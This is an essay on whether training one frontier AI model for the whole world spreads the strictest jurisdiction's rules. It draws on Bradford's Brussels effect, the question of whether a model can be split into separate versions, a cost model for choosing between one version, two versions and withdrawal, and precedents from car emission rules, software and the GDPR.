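# Does training one frontier AI model for the whole world spread the strictest jurisdiction's rules?

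## How a strict market's rules spread, and why divisibility matters

Regulatory competition is the pressure that governments put on one another's rules when firms, money and goods can cross their borders. It can weaken standards or strengthen them. Artificial intelligence is a new case. A handful of companies supply the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models, to customers in most of the world, while the laws on those systems differ between countries and between US states. If a company sells the same model everywhere, the strictest of those laws may shape what everyone gets, including people whose own legislature chose a laxer rule or none. That depends in large part on whether the company can keep separate versions for different places.

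### Races to the bottom and to the top

The older worry is a race to the bottom, in which one government relaxes its rules to attract factories, head offices or investment, its neighbours relax theirs to avoid losing out, and standards fall everywhere. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, reviewed the literature on this theory in *Exporting Standards* (2014) and concluded that later research had discredited many of its assumptions. Businesses had not moved to pollution havens in large numbers, and far less capital had fled high corporate taxes than people feared, though some examples remain.

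The worry persists for AI. *AI regulation*, a study of how states compete over AI rules, describes companies that seek out lax regimes and share some of the gains with the host government, which then has a reason to stay lax. It lists four possible outcomes: many local regimes, international harmonisation, fragmentation, and one power imposing its rules on the rest.

That last outcome predates AI. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described how trade can spread a strict jurisdiction's standards to more lenient ones, which is known as the California effect after that state's car emission rules. California has a large market and tends to adopt strict consumer and environmental regulations. A business that wants to sell there must meet the state's standards, and once it has changed its production to do so, economies of scale give it a reason to make everything that way. Buyers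 in other states then get products made to California's standards, even though their own legislatures never voted for those standards.

In *The Brussels Effect* (2012), Bradford applied the idea to the world market, with the European Union in California's place. In the de facto Brussels effect, firms voluntarily apply EU rules to what they sell outside the EU. In the de jure Brussels effect, other governments adopt EU-style laws, often because firms that already comply lobby their home governments to hold domestic rivals to the same rules. Bradford thinks the de facto effect usually occurs without the de jure one, so much of global business follows EU rules while other states keep their own laws.

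The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has so far had little of the de jure effect. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, finds that few governments are copying the Act and reports scholars' complaints that it is too complicated to serve as a template. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that the Act is so procedural and open-ended that selective borrowing in both directions between the EU and other regulators is more likely than wholesale adoption. The de facto effect is still possible, because it requires no foreign legislation, only companies that find one version cheaper or safer than two.

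### Bradford's five conditions

Many countries have strict rules that nobody outside their borders follows. Bradford therefore sets out five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet before its rules apply worldwide in practice.

The first is market size. The jurisdiction must have enough affluent consumers that foreign firms would rather adapt than leave. The relevant measure is the market's share of a firm's own sales. An EU directive on scrapping and recycling cars had almost no effect on American manufacturers, who sold virtually nothing in Europe, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers adjusted to it.

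A jurisdiction has regulatory capacity if its institutions have the expertise to write rules and the power to enforce them, above all the power to shut out firms that do not comply. Without such institutions, a large economy cannot use the size of its market to make firms follow its rules.

The jurisdiction must also prefer strict rules, because a firm that meets the highest standard will usually meet the lower ones too. The United States led on strict consumer and environmental protection until the 1980s, when the EU began to overtake it.

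Inelastic targets are things that cannot move to escape a rule. A company cannot move consumers to another jurisdiction, so it must either serve them on local terms or give them up. Capital can move, so if the EU taxed financial transactions, traders could shift their business to other financial centres.

Last comes non-divisibility, the condition in which a firm cannot legally, technically or economically keep separate versions of a product for separate markets.

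In a 2021 interview, *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford said that non-divisibility "does the most analytical work in the theory". A jurisdiction that meets the other conditions (size, capacity, strict rules and inelastic targets) can dictate what foreign firms sell inside its borders, but those conditions don't make a firm sell the same thing elsewhere. The EU's market and institutions also can't explain why a company follows one EU rule worldwide and another only in Europe, because they are much the same from one rule to the next. Divisibility can explain the difference because it varies with the product and the rule.

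It is also largely outside a legislature's control. Governments can build agencies, choose strict standards and aim them at consumers, but how a firm organises its production depends mostly on technology and business practice.

Bradford says in the same interview that some companies could divide their products but choose not to, because they want one global brand or do not want to tell some customers that others are better protected. The fact that a company behaves the same way everywhere therefore does not prove that it was unable to divide its products.

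### Legal, technical and economic non-divisibility

Vogel's California effect rested on economies of scale. Bradford counts that as one of three forms of non-divisibility, and gives examples of each.

Her legal example is the EU's 2001 decision to prohibit General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company, after US authorities had cleared the deal. Two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the stricter authority's decision applied worldwide.

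Her example of the technical form is Google, which had difficulty isolating the data it collected in Europe from the rest and so adjusted its global operations to European privacy standards. The economic form appears in the chemical industry. Dow could have made a separate range of chemicals for Europe, but it announced that all its production would comply with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation.

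Other products and practices are easy to divide by jurisdiction. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs so that they could vary release dates, content and prices by territory. An employer can pay one minimum wage in France and another in Vietnam. In such cases, companies follow a strict jurisdiction's rules only within that jurisdiction.

Genetically modified grain lies between these, and is perhaps Bradford's most useful case for thinking about AI. An American farmer who grows modified crops for the home market and unmodified crops for Europe must keep the two apart from planting onward, with separate fields, equipment, storage and shipping, protection against drifting pollen, and a system for tracing each load. Some farmers gave up on this and grew only varieties that the EU had approved. They would have had little reason to do so if the grain could have been separated at the port.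 Whether a second version is worth having therefore depends heavily on the fork point, the stage of production at which the two versions separate.

Technical non-divisibility is not permanent either. Bradford notes that it gives companies a reason to develop technology that is easier to divide, and that firms that could not separate internet searches by country when she wrote might learn to.

### How a company makes and serves a frontier model

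Where the fork point can lie for an AI model depends on how companies build it. Development has six broad stages, though developers often go back and repeat some of them.

1. Data. The developer gathers a vast stock of text, computer code, images and other material, some of it public and some under licence, and filters out what it does not want.
2. The main training run. Thousands of specialised chips work through the data, often for months, and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the material well. The result is the base model. It knows a great deal but is not yet much use as an assistant.
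3. Post-training. Further training, usually cheaper, shapes how the base model behaves. It learns from examples of good answers, from ratings, and from tasks with checkable results. This is where it picks up much of its tone and its habit of refusing certain requests.
4. Safety testing. Staff and sometimes outside evaluators probe the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the company decides which safeguards it needs and whether to release it.
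5. The serving layer. The company copies the weights to data centres and surrounds them with everything else that operates at the time of use: standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message, account checks, and safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they judge dangerous.
6. The product. Customers meet the model as a chat application, a coding tool, or a connection through which other businesses build it into their own software.

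The phrase "trained once" describes the second stage of this list. A company that wants two versions to differ in their training data must repeat nearly everything that follows, but if they differ only in a filter, it can leave the weights alone. The same copy of the model can then answer a user in Paris under one set of instructions and a user in Denver under another. In a November 2022 debate, Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford argued that selling two products costs far more if a rule forces a developer to retrain its model from scratch than if the developer only has to change the filter on the model's outputs (Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*).

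Even a model's ability depends partly on choices made after training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the time of use, points out that a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations of training in a system that answers in a single pass may take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the system reasons at length or generates many answers and combines them. A provider could in principle allow that extra computation in one country and not in another, with identical weights.

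Legislators have nevertheless focused on training. The same paper compares existing regimes that use computing thresholds and finds that all of them trigger duties based on the computing power used to train a model, and none based on the power used to run it. But a threshold only determines which models a law covers. The duties it triggers may concern testing, paperwork or how the company offers the model to the public, and some of those can differ by place even where the training cannot.

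### The argument from a single training run

According to the argument for a strong California or Brussels effect in AI, companies would want to keep selling in a strict jurisdiction that regulates how they train models. A second training run for the rest of the world would cost too much, so they would train one model to the strict standard and serve it everywhere.

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, made this argument to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives on 18 September 2025. His *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025) opposes state regulation of frontier AI and compares AI models with pork. California forbids the sale of pork from cruelly confined pigs, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in 2023. According to *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025), the Court stressed that farmers could bring all their operations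 into line, keep a separate compliant herd, or stop selling in California. Frazier argues that AI developers have no equivalent of the separate herd. He says that a pig is the same under any state's law, whereas a model trained to one state's requirements differs from a model trained to another's, and "Labs cannot afford to conduct 50 different training runs". On his argument, whatever one state demands of training therefore reaches the whole country, and in some cases billions of people abroad.

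The argument does not require a number as high as 50. A developer that wants to avoid following a strict state's training rule everywhere needs two models, one for that state and one for everybody else. If the states' rules are compatible, it can satisfy all of them with a single model built to the strictest combination. Bradford notes that firms unable to separate their markets may end up under a stricter regime than any one regulator asked for. A developer would need more training runs only if the rules contradicted each other, which Frazier fears they might.

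Frazier would leave regulation of frontier model development to Congress and let states regulate the models' use within their borders. That makes sense only if companies can follow different rules on use in different states. So although he treats requirements for "model training and release" together, his case is strong for training and much weaker for anything a company can decide when the model is used.

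People with different politics share the premise about training. In *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024), the Center for AI Policy expected large American companies to follow most of the EU's AI Act at home, because many of its requirements apply before or during training and ignoring them elsewhere would mean paying to train twice. The Center drew the opposite conclusion from Frazier's, that the United States should pass its own safety rules or else live under Europe's. It acknowledged that a company could drop some duties outside Europe, such as incident tracking and certain cybersecurity standards, but thought the savings would not justify running two sets of procedures. The White House has sided with Frazier. According to Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, its 2026 policy framework would bar states from regulating AI development.

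Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, doubted in 2022 that the EU's rules would spread so far. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, he accepted that manufacturers of physical products would probably adopt EU rules worldwide, since a factory line is expensive to duplicate. But he argued that software is easier to vary, because "code is far more flexible than a 'conveyor belt' industrialized process." A firm that builds AI for screening job applicants already makes different models for different employers, languages and countries, so it could apply the costly EU requirements only to its European models. He did expect the EU's rules to affect all of LinkedIn, because its algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users.

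Engler was writing about a draft law aimed mainly at particular uses of AI. His hiring example involves many small models already adapted to their surroundings, whereas a frontier model is one very large model that serves everybody. LinkedIn is a closer parallel for training, and it supports Frazier's argument. But the remark about flexible code applies well to the serving layer. Engler's chatbot example shows that a small practical difference can decide whether a rule spreads. He expected websites everywhere to adopt the EU's requirement to tell users they are talking to a machine, because one small notice is less trouble than two versions of a site. Phone apps might well show the notice only in Europe, because many companies already publish them country by country.

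Almada and Radu (2024) take a middle position in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, which tests the AI Act against all five of Bradford's conditions. They found that the Act's bans do not meet the non-divisibility condition at all, because a company can keep selling a forbidden application wherever it remains legal. General-purpose models looked harder to split. Smaller firms build on models that a few large developers supply, and they cannot make European versions of them because they do not control them. Even the large developers might find a separate European infrastructure too expensive. Whether general-purpose models are divisible therefore depends heavily on what a second version would cost.

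A strict rule on training can also limit its own spread by forcing developers to fork a model early, despite the expense. In the 2022 debate, Anderljung gave the example of a requirement to train models on local data. A developer that had to retrain its whole model on European data to sell in Europe would have no reason to offer that model elsewhere.

### Three channels that look alike

At least three different things could be happening when a company in California applies a European rule to a user in Brazil, so calling it the Brussels effect is not a full explanation.

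The company may have decided for itself that one version is better than two. This is the de facto effect in Bradford's sense, and it is the only one of the three that needs non-divisibility to explain it. (Reputation can produce the same behaviour, as she concedes.)

The law itself may also apply abroad. The AI Act covers providers outside the EU when people use their systems' outputs inside it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) mentions that some writers call this reach the Brussels effect, but that usage is confused. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* more accurately distinguishes such provisions from both copying by foreign legislatures and voluntary adoption by companies. The Act's reach explains why an American company must obey it when serving Europeans, but not why Brazilians would get the same model, since the company could offer them a different one without breaking the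 Act.

Some proposals go further. Perault and Ramaswamy, who work for a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and opposes such bills, argue that AB 1018, a Californian bill from 2025, could have made a developer in Washington State liable even if it never did business in California. Under a law like that, a developer could not avoid liability by making a separate version for California. The law itself would require uniform behaviour, however cheaply the company could divide its product.

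The remaining channel is a government's power over companies on its own soil. In the summer of 2026 the US government decided that only Americans could use Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. Anthropic withdrew the model on the government's instruction three days after launch, as Jindal recounts in *Border Control at the AI Frontier*. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* attributes the withdrawal to export controls, which also removed access to a restricted model called Mythos, and suggests that American security policy may now keep more frontier AI from Europeans than European regulation does. Customers abroad lost access because the US government had power over the developer, its staff and its weights, not because of the size of the American consumer market or the cost of a second version.

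California's rules are hard to classify because the state is both a large market and home to much of the industry. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI safety, in effect sets a national standard, because most major AI companies operate in California and companies are unlikely to maintain different safety practices in different states. These are separate mechanisms. A San Francisco laboratory may follow SB 53 for its Texas customers because a second set of practices would be inconvenient, or because California can regulate a company based there whatever it sells in Texas. European rules test divisibility more cleanly for American developers, since the EU has to influence them mainly through access to its market.

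## One version, two versions or withdrawal

If a government can influence a foreign developer only through access to its market, the developer has three options. It can follow the government's strict rule everywhere, follow it only in that market and sell a different version elsewhere, or stop selling in that market. The rule spreads only if following it everywhere costs the developer least.

Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, gives the example of a company that makes plastic widgets for two neighbouring jurisdictions, one of which starts to require steel. Steel costs more, and customers in the other jurisdiction don't want it. The company will normally sell steel widgets where they are required and plastic ones next door. If the steel requirement makes that market unprofitable, the company will leave it. It will sell steel in both jurisdictions only if making both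 kinds costs more than supplying steel to customers who were content with plastic.

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) work out the equivalent costs for AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote before ChatGPT's launch and about a draft of the AI Act, so some of their forecasts for particular provisions are out of date, but their analysis of costs does not depend on the draft.

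### The burden of a single version

A company that has redesigned its procedures or cleaned up its data to stay in Europe has spent that money whatever it does elsewhere. The choice between one version and two therefore depends on the burden *B*, the extra cost of applying the rule in all the other markets.

Part of *B* grows with the number of users. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of content moderation. Facebook reportedly had 15,000 to 35,000 moderators in 2021, and a company needs more of them as it gains customers, unless software can take over the work. A human oversight requirement could work the same way. The company designs the overseers' screens once but pays their wages in every country where it applies the rule.

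The rest of *B* is lost sales. If compliance makes a product slower or less capable, customers may switch to something else. This risk is greater abroad, where the compliant version competes with products that don't meet the rule, than in the strict market, where every AI product has to meet it.

*B* can also be negative. The CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its safety rules, counts as a signal of quality in Australia and New Zealand. A company that wins foreign customers by complying will sell one version everywhere, however cheap a second one would be. Frankenreiter distinguishes this voluntary compliance from the effect of costs.

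Rules on training data may well have a low *B*. Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that once a company has paid to adapt its data collection, using the same data for other markets might cost little more, unless making the model less biased also makes it much less accurate.

### Early and late forks

The company weighs *B* against the cost of a second version. The largest part of that cost is usually the duplication cost, *D*, which depends mostly on how early the two versions separate.

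Some requirements force separate versions to diverge early in development. If a system must resist attack or handle unfamiliar situations, the developer may need new data or more robust algorithms, and therefore another round of training. A requirement for representative data applies even earlier, when the developer collects the data.

A company can make a separate regional version of a product cheaply, even after customers are using it. After a 2018 revision of the rules on driver assistance, Tesla sent European cars a software update that reduced what Autopilot could do, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

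Laws with the same aim can lead a developer to create a separate version early or late in development, depending on what the regulator accepts as compliance. A law against biased outputs might prescribe the make-up of the training data. It might instead limit the bias in the answers and let the developer choose the method. The developer could then fine-tune a finished model (train it a little further on selected examples) or filter its outputs. Siegmann and Anderljung treated how far such late changes can shape a system's behaviour as largely an empirical question. If these changes work well, a law that prescribes methods is more likely to spread than an equally strict law that prescribes results, because only the first makes a second version expensive.

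An early fork costs more than the computing for a second training run. The developer also has to staff, test and update two lines of models, and it loses some economies of scale because data from one version's users may no longer improve the other. Developers replace frontier models often, so they would pay for the split again with each generation. The computing was once a modest expense. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost an estimated $4.6 million to train, and a large company could easily have afforded two such training runs.

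A company that already keeps separate versions has paid much of *D* before a new rule is introduced. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of quality management systems, the internal procedures by which a company checks its own work. If the EU demands a stricter system, a company with a single worldwide system must either upgrade it or create a second. A company that already runs separate systems for Europe and elsewhere can upgrade only the European one.

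Laws can force such a separation for unrelated reasons. China, India and Indonesia require companies to store or process some data about their residents inside the country. An AI developer therefore needs separate storage there and perhaps separate data centres, though the same weights can run in all of them. Having these in place makes it cheaper to split the serving layer later, but does little to reduce the cost of a second training run.

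### Identifying users and proving compliance

A company that offers two versions has to know which one to give each user. The identification cost, *I*, covers checking a user's internet address or asking where the user is based, and the cost of mistakes. A company will pay more for accuracy when the penalty for mistaking a European user for one outside Europe is higher.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected *I* to be low and mostly fixed, because they thought regulators would accept a good-faith check. Frankenreiter is not very concerned about it either. Location technology has kept improving, and most jurisdictions do not apply their laws to an online service that takes suitable steps to keep their residents out.

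That is reasonable for a chat application, but less reassuring for a developer that sells access to its model to other businesses, because an internet address may show where a customer's server is but not where people use the results. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) notes that the Act also binds foreign providers whose models reach users in the EU. A developer could therefore come under the Act unexpectedly if a recruitment firm in Texas used a model meant only for Americans to screen applicants for an office in Munich. The developer can forbid this in its contract, but it then has to decide how thoroughly to check that customers comply.

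Verification cost, *V*, is the cost of proving that a product complies, separate from the cost of making it comply. A company with one version can reuse much of the evidence it prepared for the EU when another regulator asks for evidence. If the company has two versions, tests of one may reveal little about the other.

*V* can make even a small technical change expensive. Much of the cost of developing a medical device goes on studies to show that it is safe and effective. Manufacturers tend to sell one device worldwide, partly because they would have to repeat those studies for a different one. In AI, two versions that differ only in a filter can share most of the evidence about the underlying model. Separately trained models can share much less, so an early fork tends to raise *V* along with *D*. If no government outside the strict market asks for proof, *V* may be close to zero.

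### The choice as a formula

Let *P* be the profit that the company would make in the strict market after paying to comply there. The cost of adapting to the rule is then:

**the smallest of *B*, *D + I + V*, and *P***

If *B* is smallest, the company sells one version everywhere and the rule spreads. If *D + I + V* is smallest, it sells two versions and the rule affects only the strict jurisdiction. If *P* is smallest, the company withdraws from that jurisdiction.

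The following table uses invented figures, in millions of dollars. Complying inside the strict market is assumed to cost nothing. The column for a second version includes the cost of identification and verification.

| Situation | Burden abroad (*B*) | Second version (*D + I + V*) | Profit of the strict market (*P*) | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rule, second training run | 50 | 500 | 300 | One version everywhere |
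| Light rule, late fork | 50 | 5 | 300 | Two versions |
| Heavy rule, second training run | 800 | 500 | 300 | Withdrawal |

The light rule spreads when a second version requires another training run, but applies only in the strict market when a filter is enough. This is the familiar argument about divisibility. In the less familiar case of the heavy rule, the developer withdraws from the strict market and offers the less strict version elsewhere, even though the product is just as hard to divide.

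If the burden of the rule rose from 50 million to 800 million, the company would switch from one version to withdrawal at 300 million. It would never make two versions, because a second training run costs more than the strict market is worth. Non-divisibility therefore leaves the company to compare only *B* with *P*, so a strict rule that forces an early fork can lead the company either to adopt the rule worldwide or to withdraw.

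The cost of compliance inside the strict market also affects whether a company stays. Siegmann and Anderljung mention regulatory costs of up to 17% of the investment in a high-risk AI system. In the invented example, if the company had to spend 260 million to comply in the strict market, *P* would fall from 300 million to 40 million, and even the light rule would drive it out unless it could make a cheap late fork. In practice, a company has to know the cheapest way of staying before it can decide whether to stay, although Siegmann and Anderljung treat staying as the first decision and selling one version or two as the second.

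### Withdrawal and delay

Bradford holds that companies rarely give up the EU market. That fits the consumer goods on which she built her theory, but it assumes that *P* usually exceeds the burden of the rules, and a sufficiently burdensome rule could make leaving the better choice. In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung estimated that the EU made up at least 15% of the world AI market. If a developer made exactly 15% of its profit there and could afford only one version, it would do better to leave than to accept a rule that cut its profit elsewhere by more than about 18%.

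Companies have left markets because of regulation before. In a summary of their study *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold mention Google's departure from China over its censorship laws. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American corporate governance law of 2002, is a less clear case. Bradford reports a debate over whether it raised standards worldwide or drove foreign listings away from American stock exchanges. A company can move its listing more easily than a developer can replace European customers, so the comparison probably overstates the risk that AI developers will withdraw.

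Withdrawal can also be partial. OpenAI's early guidelines for GPT-3 barred applications that helped decide who should get credit, a job or housing. The draft AI Act would have classed these uses as high-risk. Siegmann and Anderljung pointed out that such exclusions could weaken the Brussels effect, because a developer that keeps its model out of regulated uses has less reason to make it meet the requirements for those uses.

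But leaving may cost more than *P*. A company that leaves still has to keep out users in the strict market, so it has some identification cost. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may cover even models that a company never releases to the public. A developer that gave up its European sales could therefore still have some duties under the Act.

A company can also launch elsewhere first and enter the strict market later, once it has found a cheaper way to comply or understands better what the law requires. Siegmann and Anderljung expected some suppliers to do this, and Meta and Apple have since held back AI products from Europe, citing legal uncertainty.

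The formula can include delay as a fourth option. Suppose the 300 million in the example is the profit over a model's commercial life of twelve months, and that in three months the developer's engineers could find a way to meet the heavy rule with a filter costing 5 million. Waiting would lose 75 million in profit, and releasing a separate version with the filter would bring the total cost to 80 million, far less than the 300 million lost by withdrawing. Under the light rule, the developer would still sell one version everywhere immediately, because that costs only 50 million.

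Delaying a release in the strict market does not spread that market's rule. Users elsewhere get the unrestricted product first, and by the time the strict market gets its version, the developer has often found a late point in production at which to split off a separate version. Delay also does more harm when products age quickly. Three months is a quarter of the life of a model replaced after a year, and half the life of one replaced after six months.

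### Nested and conflicting rules

So far the example has assumed one jurisdiction with a strict rule and laxer rules or none everywhere else. Siegmann and Anderljung openly make the same simplification, treating a product that complies with EU law as legal everywhere. Under this assumption, "the strictest rule" has a clear meaning. Frankenreiter calls such rules nested, meaning that anything that satisfies the stricter one also satisfies the laxer one.

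Suppose one country requires AI companies to delete users' conversations within 30 days. If a second country allows 60 days, the two rules are nested, and deletion within 30 days satisfies both. If the second country instead requires companies to keep conversations for at least 7 days so that the police can consult them, neither rule is stricter overall, but they overlap, and a company can obey both by deleting each conversation when it is between 7 and 30 days old. If the second country requires companies to keep conversations for at least 90 days, the rules conflict, and no single policy is legal in both places.

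When rules overlap, a single version has to satisfy all of them, so the company must count their combined burden in *B*.

When jurisdictions' rules conflict, a company can't offer one version everywhere. Frankenreiter notes that the legal scholars Michael Knoll and Ruth Mason call this the "Balkans Effect". The company must split its product or leave at least one of the markets. It could apply different policies on storing conversations without much trouble, but a conflict over training would be harder to handle. If two countries each required developers to train their models only on local data, no single model could serve both, and a company that found a second training run too expensive would build for the more profitable country and abandon the other.

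It is uncertain how common conflicts will be. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the EU would gain from regulating first, because later legislators would have a reason to keep their laws compatible with the EU's to spare their exporters trouble. They also thought companies that had already paid to meet the EU's rules would be more likely to keep following them elsewhere, even if another government passed incompatible rules.

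Lancieri and colleagues are more pessimistic and consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term. Governments that see AI as a matter of national security or identity may accept the disadvantages of incompatible rules, and companies would then have to develop separate products or abandon some markets. Their argument is strongest for rules about political content and data, where governments want different things. A requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities is easier to reconcile with other countries' laws, since few governments would forbid the test.

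### Reputation, enforcement and bargaining

The formula does not account for customers who object when a company gives other people a better version. Consumer groups have criticised Nestlé for following lower standards in factories in countries such as the Philippines than in Europe, even though it does not sell those factories' goods in the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung think AI companies may be especially exposed to such criticism, because the press watches them closely and their own employees have campaigned against company policies.

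Selling two versions can also damage a company's reputation. In the invented example, the company splits its product under the light rule because a late fork costs 5 million and uniform compliance costs 50 million. Reputational damage of more than 45 million would make a single version cheaper. That damage occurs only if the public notices the difference and thinks it unfair. People might think that of a missing safety feature, but those outside the strict market may be glad to have a version that refuses fewer requests.

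Reputation and custom matter most when the other costs are tiny. A notice telling users that they are talking to a machine costs almost nothing to show, whether everywhere or only in Europe, so the formula gives no firm prediction. Siegmann and Anderljung were less sure than Engler that such notices would spread, and thought it would depend on whether customers came to see disclosure as a sign of honesty.

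*B* also depends on competitors' choices. It falls for every leading developer if they all adopt the strict version, because none of them then loses customers to a less restricted rival. Siegmann and Anderljung therefore expected a market with few companies to favour uniform products. They cite the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, which Google, Facebook and other large companies applied worldwide.

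Frankenreiter expects large companies to be more inclined to offer separate versions, all else being equal. A company with many customers in lax jurisdictions pays more to extend a strict rule to them, while the cost of creating a second version may be much the same for large and small companies. For frontier AI, this argument applies best to rules whose burden grows with use, such as human oversight, or that reduce sales by making the product worse. It applies less to a training rule that a developer can satisfy once, at a fixed cost, without harming the model.

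A company may also break the rule and hope that nobody enforces it. In the regulatory game that Lancieri and colleagues describe, companies first choose whether to comply or evade. If they evade, the regulator either tolerates this or steps up enforcement, and the companies may respond by leaving. Slow enforcement of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gave companies some reason to risk evasion. A 2021 report by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved.

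Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

Because the fine depends on worldwide turnover, it can exceed everything a company earns in Europe. A hypothetical company with a turnover of 20 billion faces a maximum fine of 600 million. If it expects a 5% chance of paying that fine for ignoring the light rule, the expected cost is 30 million, less than the 50 million it would spend on following the rule everywhere. At 10%, the expected cost is 60 million, so compliance is cheaper.

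Stronger enforcement does not always favour compliance, though. If the law is so unclear that the company expects a 50% chance of the maximum fine even if it does its best to comply, the expected fine is 300 million. That wipes out its profit from the strict market, so it may as well leave.

Finally, the formula treats the rule as fixed, but companies and regulators negotiate over it. On 11 September 2026, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The Commission also said it was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

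Companies can threaten to leave, and they know their own costs better than the regulator does, so they have a reason to exaggerate a rule's burden. An announced delay or withdrawal may therefore reflect a real cost, an attempt to soften the law, or both.

The developer and the regulator also have a reason to compromise. If the heavy rule in the example drives the developer out, the developer loses 300 million and the strict market loses the model. If the regulator accepts a filter that costs 5 million in place of a change to training, the developer stays and local users keep the product, with whatever protection the filter gives them. The filter also makes the product divisible, so users in other countries get the unfiltered version.

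## What cars, software and privacy law showed about splitting products

Companies in older industries have had to choose whether to sell one version of a product or two. The California effect got its name from car regulation, but the history of cars fits the theory less well than the name suggests.

### California cars and 49-state cars

American law allowed two kinds of car for decades, contrary to the usual account that General Motors builds to California's standards for the whole country. Frankenreiter quotes that account from the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu.

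California began regulating car emissions in 1957, almost ten years before the federal government started a national programme. By 1967 several other states were preparing to follow, and carmakers asked Congress for a single national standard. According to the National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources*, Congress barred states from setting their own standards for new cars but made an exception for California. The concern was that carmakers could face 50 sets of requirements, and Frazier now raises the same concern about training runs. A Senate committee thought the industry could cope if it was "confronted with only one potential variation".

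Later Congresses kept the number of versions of a car that manufacturers had to build at two. Because manufacturers already had to build cars for California, Congress let other states adopt California's standards from 1977, but only if they copied them exactly. In 1990 it barred those states from doing anything that would create a "third vehicle", different from both the California car and what legislators called the 49-state car.

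Separate Californian and federal versions of a car model were still a real possibility in December 2000, 33 years after Congress made its exception. That month California adopted a rule for cases in which the federal version met stricter standards than the Californian one. Manufacturers then had to sell the federal version in California too, according to CARB (2019), the state's air regulator. The rule would have had little purpose if every model already came in a single version.

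Making two versions of a car is expensive, because they differ in both design and manufacturing. But emission equipment also adds to the cost of each vehicle, so the burden *B* of applying California's standards everywhere grew with every car sold in the other 49 states, while much of the cost of designing a second version was fixed. Identifying which state's rules applied was simple, because dealers know which state they are selling in.

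Governments did much to bring the two versions together. In June 1997 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) largely aligned federal and Californian standards and test procedures. Companies that joined its voluntary National Low Emission Vehicle programme could then design and test their cars to one set of standards nationwide. Manufacturers were willing to join if the northeastern states made a binding commitment to the programme, and EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1998) dealt with those commitments. The states' alternative was to adopt California's standards one by one. Each state that did so would have left carmakers with fewer customers under the laxer rules, and so less to gain from making a second version.

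The end of the split is hard to date, since California's rule of 2000 came after this bargain. Still, there is more evidence that strict laws spread than that companies voluntarily built every car to California's standards. Frankenreiter notes that Vogel's own book doesn't claim that carmakers redesigned cars for states without similar rules. Vogel described how companies that had to meet strict standards gained a reason to lobby for them elsewhere. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) credits California's 1990 low-emission programme with helping to define the federal standards.

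Some Californian rules could hardly have spread through uniform production, because they set quotas that a company could fill with one or two models while leaving the rest of its range unchanged. In 2001, for example, the state required carmakers to produce between 4,450 and 15,450 zero-emission vehicles from 2003, according to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026).

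### Splits made in software

Siegmann and Anderljung use Tesla as an example of a company splitting its product late and at little cost. Tesla had already built the more capable version of Autopilot, and it limited the feature in Europe with a software update, without changing the cars' hardware. Limiting it worldwide would have made the cars less appealing to buyers in countries that had not required the change.

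The kind of rule mattered as much as the software. If regulators had instead required Autopilot to get better at recognising obstacles, Tesla might have had to collect new data and retrain the system, and it would then have had little reason to keep the improvement from Americans. Companies can easily limit the removal of a function to one market, but they may offer a required improvement everywhere even if they could limit that too.

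Apple's response to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms, followed the Tesla pattern. In March 2024 Apple began letting iPhone users in the EU install apps from rival marketplaces. In the United States, its own App Store remained the only ordinary way to install apps. The phones were the same, and Apple could use a customer's account country and the device's location to decide who was eligible. Apple earns commission on App Store sales, so allowing rival marketplaces worldwide would have put that income at risk in countries where no law required the change. Siegmann and Anderljung had guessed in 2022 that much of the Act would not have a strong effect on products outside Europe.

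### How American websites responded to the GDPR

Researchers have tested the theory most thoroughly on privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, gives people rights to see, correct and delete the data that companies hold about them. The law does not normally apply when an American company deals with an American customer. Yet Google and Facebook announced changes for users everywhere that spring, and many commentators took this as proof of the Brussels effect.

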